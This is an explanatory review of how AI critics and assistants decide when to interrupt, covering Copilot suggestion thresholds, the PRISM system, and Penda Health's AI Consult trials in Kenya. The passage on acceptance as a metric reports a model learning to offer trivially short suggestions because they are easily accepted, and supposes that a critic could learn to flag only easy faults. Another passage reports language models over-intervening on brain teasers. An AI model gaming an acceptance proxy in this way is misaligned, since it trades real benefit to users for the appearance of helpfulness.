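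More recent systems can measure attention directly. Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *Can providing feedback on gaze and mental-effort synchrony improve pair programming performance?*, tracked the eyes of programmers debugging in pairs. They measured how much the partners looked at the same code, and used changes in pupil size to estimate how hard each was thinking. One version of their system gave feedback when these measures crossed a threshold, and another when it forecast that they would. The forecasting version led to better debugging in less time and relied less on intrusive messages. However, Golrang and Sharma tested the two versions in separate studies, and most people do not work with an eye tracker.

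People can supply some of the information themselves. HYDRA included a questionnaire that professional kitchen designers used with their clients, about matters such as family size and cooking habits. The answers activated what Fischer and colleagues call specific critics. The message about Bob's left-handed cook came from one of these. HYDRA had searched its stored arguments about kitchen design for left-handedness and turned the one argument it found into a rule. The program updated these rules whenever Bob changed his answers.

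In the threshold, a stated goal changes *H*. A dishwasher on the right causes a left-handed cook some trouble every day, but it does a right-handed cook no harm, so the critic has no reason to speak. Bob answers the questionnaire once, whereas he would have to dismiss an irrelevant message each time it appeared. But he may leave out something important, such as a child who will use the kitchen, and never see the critiques it would have switched on. Fischer and colleagues expected specific critics to be less intrusive, but had not yet tested them with professional designers in their normal work.

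*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* found that writers who used its assistant also made such choices in advance, treating the setup of their partners as a way to plan what help they would need.

### Learning from what people accept

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, applied a similar threshold to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in grey text when a programmer stops typing. These suggestions are not critiques, but the tool faces the same choice between speaking and staying silent. Their threshold for the probability that the programmer will accept a suggestion is:

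$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting it} - \text{time to edit it after accepting it}}$$

Suppose a programmer takes five seconds to check a Copilot suggestion, ten to edit it and 30 to write the code themselves. If the suggestion appears without delay, Copilot should show it only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

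Most of these quantities proved too hard to estimate. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They therefore predicted only the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion, and hid suggestions for which that chance was low. Their data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them.

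On past records, the method could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive setting, which did not count the computing time saved by not generating suggestions, hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. These rejection rates are high partly because programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions in the test data. The first setting would have hidden about 6% of the suggestions they accepted, and the second about a fifth.

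Mozannar and colleagues also found that a programmer's state of mind helps predict whether they will accept a suggestion. In a smaller study, 21 programmers looked back over their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with these labels and 62% without them. Adding the programmer's identity to the larger model helped only slightly. People's current activity may matter more than their general habits, but a program cannot interrupt them every few seconds to find out what they are doing.

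Tools in daily use can also learn when to wait. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month study by Al Awad and colleagues in which delaying code suggestions on the basis of feedback raised the acceptance rate from 4.9% to 18.6%.

### Why programmers stop for an alert

Criticism that a critic considers worth raising is of little use if the person doesn't consider it worth attending to. In *Toward Reducing Fault Fix Time*, Layman, Williams and St. Amant (2007) studied how programmers decide whether to act on an alert. They recruited 18 programmers at a university, 13 of whom had some professional experience. While the programmers worked on a small medical billing program, a panel in the editor reported faults that the researchers had planted. Each alert gave a description, a location, a severity from 1 to 3 and the probability that the fault was real. About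 a minute after an alert appeared, the researcher stopped the programmer and asked why they had or hadn't dealt with it.

Nine programmers mentioned the description of the fault, and nine mentioned its relevance to their current task. About half considered the stated probability or severity, mostly when the description and their own experience were not enough to decide. Five said they would need to trust the tool first. One said that after two alerts with a probability of 1.0 turned out to be real errors, they would "definitely, certainly start looking at this".

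Many wanted to finish something before they looked at an alert. Seven would wait until the end of the line they were typing, and five until the end of a section. Some waited to avoid losing a thought, and others because the alert might disappear once the code was complete.

The programmers often misjudged an alert's relevance. Every fault Layman and colleagues had chosen would stop the current task from working, yet four programmers thought an alert was about unrelated code. Six made the opposite mistake and blamed the line they were typing for a fault elsewhere. Programmers also commonly failed to see how an alert related to the code it pointed to. So even when a critic correctly calculates that a fault matters, it has to explain the connection, or its message will take up time without saving any.

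Layman and colleagues present their conclusions as conjectures. One is that programmers should be able to set the severity of each type of fault and choose when alerts appear. One researcher carried out and analysed all the interviews, and some programmers waited for alerts because they knew about the tool.

### Language models that choose when to speak

A language model can judge from a person's unfinished work whether to comment, without needing a separate rule for each type of error. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol watched through a phone camera as people solved calculus problems on paper. At regular intervals, it received the latest and earlier views of the page and decided whether to send a message.

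Kotalwar and colleagues randomly assigned 117 adults to this tutor or to one of two that only answered questions, one of which could see the page. The tutor that spoke unasked pointed out more errors and gave more direct hints. People found its help supportive rather than intrusive, and about a third wanted it more often. But the groups' scores on a test afterwards did not differ detectably. An exploratory analysis suggested a benefit for people who knew little calculus beforehand, which would fit the argument that those who most need help are least able to ask for it.

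Other evidence suggests that language models speak too readily. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared models with people who monitored a student solving brain teasers. On six questions that the student would have answered correctly alone, the models intervened 72% of the time and people 37%. With full information, the models never intervened on these questions, while people still did so 40% of the time. The models therefore seem to err mainly in judging whether the student needs help. Six questions are too few to settle this, but if it is right, giving a model better information about the student would be a more precise remedy than telling it to interrupt less.

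Some developers have put Horvitz's calculation in front of the model. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system that estimates both the chance that the user needs help and the chance that the user would accept it. It intervenes only if:

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}$$

Here $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of failing to help. If the two costs are equal, the chance of acceptance must be at least 50% when the user certainly needs help, and at least 80% when the chance of need is only 25%. When a case is close to the threshold, the system reasons for longer before deciding.

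Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks. False alarms made up 23% of its offers of help, compared with 50% for an earlier system. Part of that improvement came from a newer language model. Without PRISM, that model had a false-alarm rate of 27% and missed about a quarter of the opportunities to help. With PRISM, it missed about 1%. PRISM therefore reduced the model's missed opportunities much more than its false alarms.

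A small program can make this decision. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model to choose both when to call on a language model and which files or web pages to point it to. The small model takes 11 milliseconds per event, and it improved the F1 scores of all 14 language models they tried, by an average of 16.7 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and missed opportunities. But when they removed only the decision about when to speak, the average score fell by 3.2 points, so most of the improvement must have come from the context and instructions the language models received.

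Both teams used the same benchmark with different automated judges. In Fu and colleagues' baseline test, 73% of the offers from one language model, Qwen3-8B, were judged correct, compared with 15% in Liu and colleagues'. The scores are useful for comparing systems within each study, but they are little help in estimating how often a critic would be wrong in someone's daily work.

### When the inputs are wrong

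The calculation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the critic gives a 10% probability of error, the person has erred about 10% of the time. When Fu and colleagues tested a model they had not calibrated, a fixed threshold of 50% scored 80.7 on F1, while thresholds calculated from costs and the model's estimate of need scored 70.3. After they trained the model to give better probabilities, the calculated thresholds worked better than fixed ones.

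Developers can calibrate a critic by comparing its past estimates with what turned out to be true. Until they have enough data for that, a fixed threshold is safer. Small errors near a threshold do little harm, since the options are almost equally good there. If the handle is 15% likely to be wrong but the critic estimates 25%, it speaks at the pause, and Bob loses an average of 15 seconds compared with silence. Misjudging the worktop can do more harm. If the critic estimates 0.1% when the true figure is 5%, it stays silent, and he loses an average of 27 minutes compared with its speaking now.

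The harm of an interruption and the benefit of a correct message are harder to estimate, because both differ between people. Five or six of the programmers studied by Layman and colleagues said they dealt with any alert as soon as it appeared, so even a quiet signal would interrupt them. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) makes the point about benefit using chess, where the best move may require a continuation that a weaker player won't find. If an assistant can intervene only once, it should recommend the move that gives this player the best chances. A critic should likewise give little weight to a fault that the person can't correct.

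LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, since most people can tell whether they are getting too many messages but few could put a utility on an unwanted one. A threshold is also easier to inspect than a learned policy. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found nine systems that learned when to intervene and six that used rules or thresholds. It describes rules as brittle when conditions change, and learned policies as better suited to individuals but harder to vouch for.

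The user who sets a threshold, though, may not be the one who suffers from a missed error. Bob has to put up with the interruptions, but the family will have to cook in the kitchen. It makes sense for him to choose how and when he hears about mismatched handles, and for his firm to decide which safety faults he must hear about. The harm done by missed help and false alarms also changes during a project. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats it as constant, although missed help does more harm near a deadline and false alarms do less when someone is visibly stuck.

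Acceptance is easy to record but can be a misleading measure of benefit. Mozannar and colleagues had a model choose how much of a correct solution to suggest, based on the predicted chance of acceptance. When the program already contained at least a line of the solution, the model's top choice for over 60 of 164 problems lay within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was only the first word or symbol. Short suggestions are easy to accept because they contain little that could be wrong. A critic trained the same way might learn to report misspelt words but not flawed arguments.

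It is also hard to predict whether people will accept a critique. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by the AI code reviewer CodeRabbit that had received replies. Developers had rejected 56.3% of them. The researchers trained small language models to predict rejection, so that a tool could hold back unwelcome comments, and the best model reached an F1 of 76%. If that score measures how well it identified rejected comments, a program that predicted rejection every time would have scored about 72%. In *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), a model trained on developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings predicted them correctly 62% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time.

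A better approach is to use acceptance to estimate how welcome a message will be, and to estimate its benefit from what happens to the work. Developers could have experts check a random sample of cases, including those where the critic stayed silent, and count the remaining faults. Fu and colleagues' results support estimating welcome and benefit separately. When their system considered only the chance of acceptance, 62.5% of its offers were false alarms.

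Rare, grave errors are the hardest case. Horvitz's calculation in principle preserves warnings about them, since a large *H* lowers the threshold, but a filter that only predicts whether a comment will be accepted does not use *H*. Other filters can also remove these warnings. In the code reviewer described in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), several language models examine each change, and another then removes any comment that only one of them made. This should remove many false alarms, but also any warning about a serious fault that only one model found.

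But a lower threshold produces more false alarms. If the critic speaks whenever the worktop is at least 0.5% likely to be wrong, up to 199 in 200 of its messages may be false alarms, and Bob will stop reading them. The critic should therefore also count each message's effect on later ones. Suppose each false alarm makes Bob 0.1 percentage points less likely to read future warnings, and those warnings would save him 6,000 minutes in total. A false alarm then loses him another six minutes on top of the original three, which raises the threshold to about 1.5%.

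The designer can exempt a few types of error from the calculation, so that the critic always reports them. Fu and colleagues recommend hard constraints so that a system like theirs cannot suppress critical security warnings. The list of exemptions has to stay short, because each addition brings back some of the false alarms that the threshold was meant to prevent. The critic can keep other comments it holds back where the person can find them. Mozannar and colleagues propose a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden suggestions.

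People may also read too much into a critic's silence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that sometimes withheld its prediction and told clinicians when it did. This partly protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also became more likely to miss conditions that needed treatment. If Bob takes silence to mean that the worktop is fine, he may check it less carefully than he would have without a critic, so $u_{QE}$ should be lower. It would take him almost no effort to read a line in the corner of the plan saying that nobody has checked the worktop's length.

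## A clinical critic in live use: AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult is a machine critic that reviews a patient's record while the clinician is still seeing the patient. Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, launched it in February 2024. Less than a year later, Penda replaced it with a version that changed who initiated the criticism, when it came and how intrusive it was.

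Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a year of supervised work. Clinical officers treat people of all ages for almost any complaint, often with no senior colleague to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first gave them reminders based on fixed rules. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other efforts to improve care were under way at the same time. But the rules covered only some common conditions, so Penda turned to a language model, which can comment on any case.

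### Version 1: a button

In the first version, a clinician who wanted feedback pressed a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a long review, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. The program sent the record, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model and showed the reply in a text box. Clinicians chose the summary about four times as often as the long review.

Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits. That is probably the level use eventually reached, since Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the first eight months and averaged 22%.

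Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff and found that clinicians tended not to press the button when a case looked familiar. They conclude that clinicians' overconfidence will make a tool that waits for a request less effective, and say that Penda designed the second version with this in mind. This is the usual argument for unprompted critique, that people do not ask about errors they do not suspect. But Obong'o and colleagues did not check the visits in which clinicians skipped the tool, so they could not tell how often that confidence was misplaced.

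Clinicians who did press the button often left the record unchanged. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked for the long review. In 62%, the advice led to no change in the record. In 362 visits, about a quarter, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

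The panel also judged that 115 of the replies contained potentially harmful advice, although Penda's own check of 100 cases had found none. Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice at least partly, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice. The comparison may be unfair, because a clinician can "follow" some harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas following a correct critique takes effort. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the tool had mostly let a mistake pass, for example by endorsing a treatment already in the clinician's notes.

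OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that clinicians made limited use of version 1 partly because asking for help interrupted their time with the patient.

### Version 2: three colours

Penda introduced the second version in January 2025. It reviews every visit in the background, using OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The clinician presses a button | The program reviews every visit unasked |
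| Timing | Whenever the clinician asks | When the clinician leaves a key field in the record |
| Intrusiveness | A text box that the clinician has requested | A green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up |

The key fields are the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Clinicians usually reach a small natural pause when they move from one to the next.

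Penda had first tried running the review when a clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. That is a more obvious break in the work, but it came too late. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it.

Even with the new trigger, the timing depended on how clinicians worked. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit. Replies also slowed once many clinicians were using the tool, until engineers brought the average wait below three seconds. Penda considered speed more important than the better reasoning of slower models, because advice is of little use after the clinician has moved on.

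Green means the program has found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but can do so without changing the plan. In the terms used for other critics, yellow is a negotiated interruption and red is an immediate one, but neither is a hard stop.

An early design had only the red pop-ups. Testing showed that many moderate problems were worth mentioning but didn't justify interrupting the clinician, so Penda added the bell. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

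A yellow alert can change a diagnosis. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a murmur and referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. This is one case, and it does not show how often clinicians leave such alerts unopened.

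### Repeated pop-ups and the threshold for red

Testing also exposed a fault in how the program detected pauses. A clinician might record the main complaint and start typing the clinical notes, only for a red alert about the complaint to appear. When the clinician clicked to acknowledge the alert, the program treated the click as a natural pause and reviewed the half-written notes. That review could produce another red alert, and acknowledging it would trigger yet another review. Engineers stopped the loop by excluding these clicks from the events that start a review.

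Penda sets the thresholds between colours in words rather than numbers. Its instructions to the model define each colour for each part of the visit and give examples. The alert is red if vital signs such as temperature and pulse are missing, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis.

At first, gaps in the patient's history also produced far too many red alerts. The criticisms were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking more than Penda thought realistic, so it relaxed the threshold. After the launch, Penda also stopped the tool from recommending tests its clinics could not perform, and from flagging children's records that had no blood pressure reading, which its staff do not routinely take.

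### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the program ran invisibly and logged the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues could therefore compare how many visits in each group were "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the visit was still red at its last review.

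At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. The pop-ups were the tool's most forceful signal, but they made little difference. According to OpenAI, clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were. Some alerts also arrived slowly or did not always appear.

One patient from this period, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, later died. The program had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them. The program was not yet recording acknowledgements.

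In March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Respected colleagues explained the tool and gave weekly coaching. Penda told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with other people's, and recognised those who did well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end.

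Clinicians may have learned to get better colours from the program without improving care, especially when colleagues were tracking their scores. Korom and colleagues compared the colours with the ratings of independent physicians, who reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found a significant error for each final colour.

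| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Tests | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Treatment | 34% | 54% | 68% |

A red alert about diagnosis or treatment was therefore a useful warning, but the colour shown for tests gave clinicians almost no information. By the physicians' standard, a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error, and a clinician who took the tick as approval might stop looking for errors.

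The alerts also changed what clinicians wrote before they received any criticism on a visit. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first review came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Corbett and Anderson's programming students and Sumner and colleagues' telephone-menu designers also adjusted their work to avoid criticism they expected. The clinicians may have learned better medicine or how to write notes that the program wouldn't flag. Korom and colleagues favour the first explanation, and several clinicians did call AI Consult a learning tool.

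Some alerts were hard to avoid. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

### Fewer errors on paper

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits. The headline results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, cover only the period after the campaign began.

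| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

From March, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Those figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, which is a worthwhile improvement but still a high error rate.

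The larger reductions from March suggest the campaign helped, but the estimates for the two periods are imprecise and the figures for tests moved the other way.

The physicians judged the visits from the written record alone. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the apparent improvement may be better documentation of the same care. History-taking, where it is easiest to look better by writing more, improved the most. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

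The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The gap was largest where the tool had run many reviews, so clinicians were probably using the extra time to deal with its comments. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, but more than a third did not answer.

OpenAI employees co-wrote the study. OpenAI also funded it, selected the physicians who rated the records, and makes the model that the tool uses. Random assignment and blind rating offer some protection against bias, but an independent test was still needed.

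The study's best-known number is also slightly wrong. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page lists 20,859 visits for the group with the tool, where the paper has 20,589. Someone probably swapped two digits, and the error makes no practical difference to the results.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. About eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

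### The 2026 trial and its two headline figures

A trial focused on patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the randomised trial, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

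The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. Yet WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

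Both figures come from the trial. The first is a simple count, which was slightly higher with the tool. The second comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Its odds ratio of 0.77 means that the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool than for comparable patients without it.

The two can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose a critic cuts failures by a quarter at two clinics, from 4% to 3% at the first and from 1% to 0.75% at the second. If 800 of the 1,000 patients in the critic's group attend the first clinic, but only 200 of the 1,000 in the other group do, the raw count will be about 26 failures with the critic and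 16 without it, even though the critic reduces failures at both clinics.

The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but the trial found no significant difference. The figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the result is compatible with a substantial improvement, no effect or a slight worsening. "A 23% decrease" is also a poor description, since the number of failures did not decrease.

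Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The control group may also have benefited indirectly, because its clinicians worked in the same buildings as those with the tool, and some may have used it in the earlier study.

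### Better records, and alerts that clinicians partly followed

The trial did find better records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for each of the three. This agrees with the 2025 study, but clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been partly rating the tool's own text.

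More specific measures of care showed little change. Clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. But they spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost four cents per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen in the earlier study had largely disappeared.

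The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Uptake was far higher than for most of the drug alerts in other hospitals, even though Penda added no incentives for the trial.

The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, but clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232. So in at least 484 cases, the clinician had followed some of the advice and the physicians still disapproved. All of these would count as successes if a log recorded only whether the clinician changed something.

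### Which change helped

Both studies compared the second version with no tool, not with the first version. Besides changing the initiative, timing and intrusiveness, Penda had shortened the advice and added a summary of Kenyan guidelines. In the 2025 study, the tool also came with training and a campaign to encourage its use. None of the improvement can therefore be credited to a single change.

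Removing the button meant that the program reviewed every visit, including those in which a confident clinician would not have asked for a review. But in the first weeks of 2025, clinicians who received its unprompted red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as clinicians who never saw them.

Penda could test each choice separately with its existing system. For example, it could show serious concerns as pop-ups to half its clinicians and as yellow bells to the rest, while keeping the model, trigger and training the same for everyone. The invisible version would still provide a comparison in which clinicians see no criticism.
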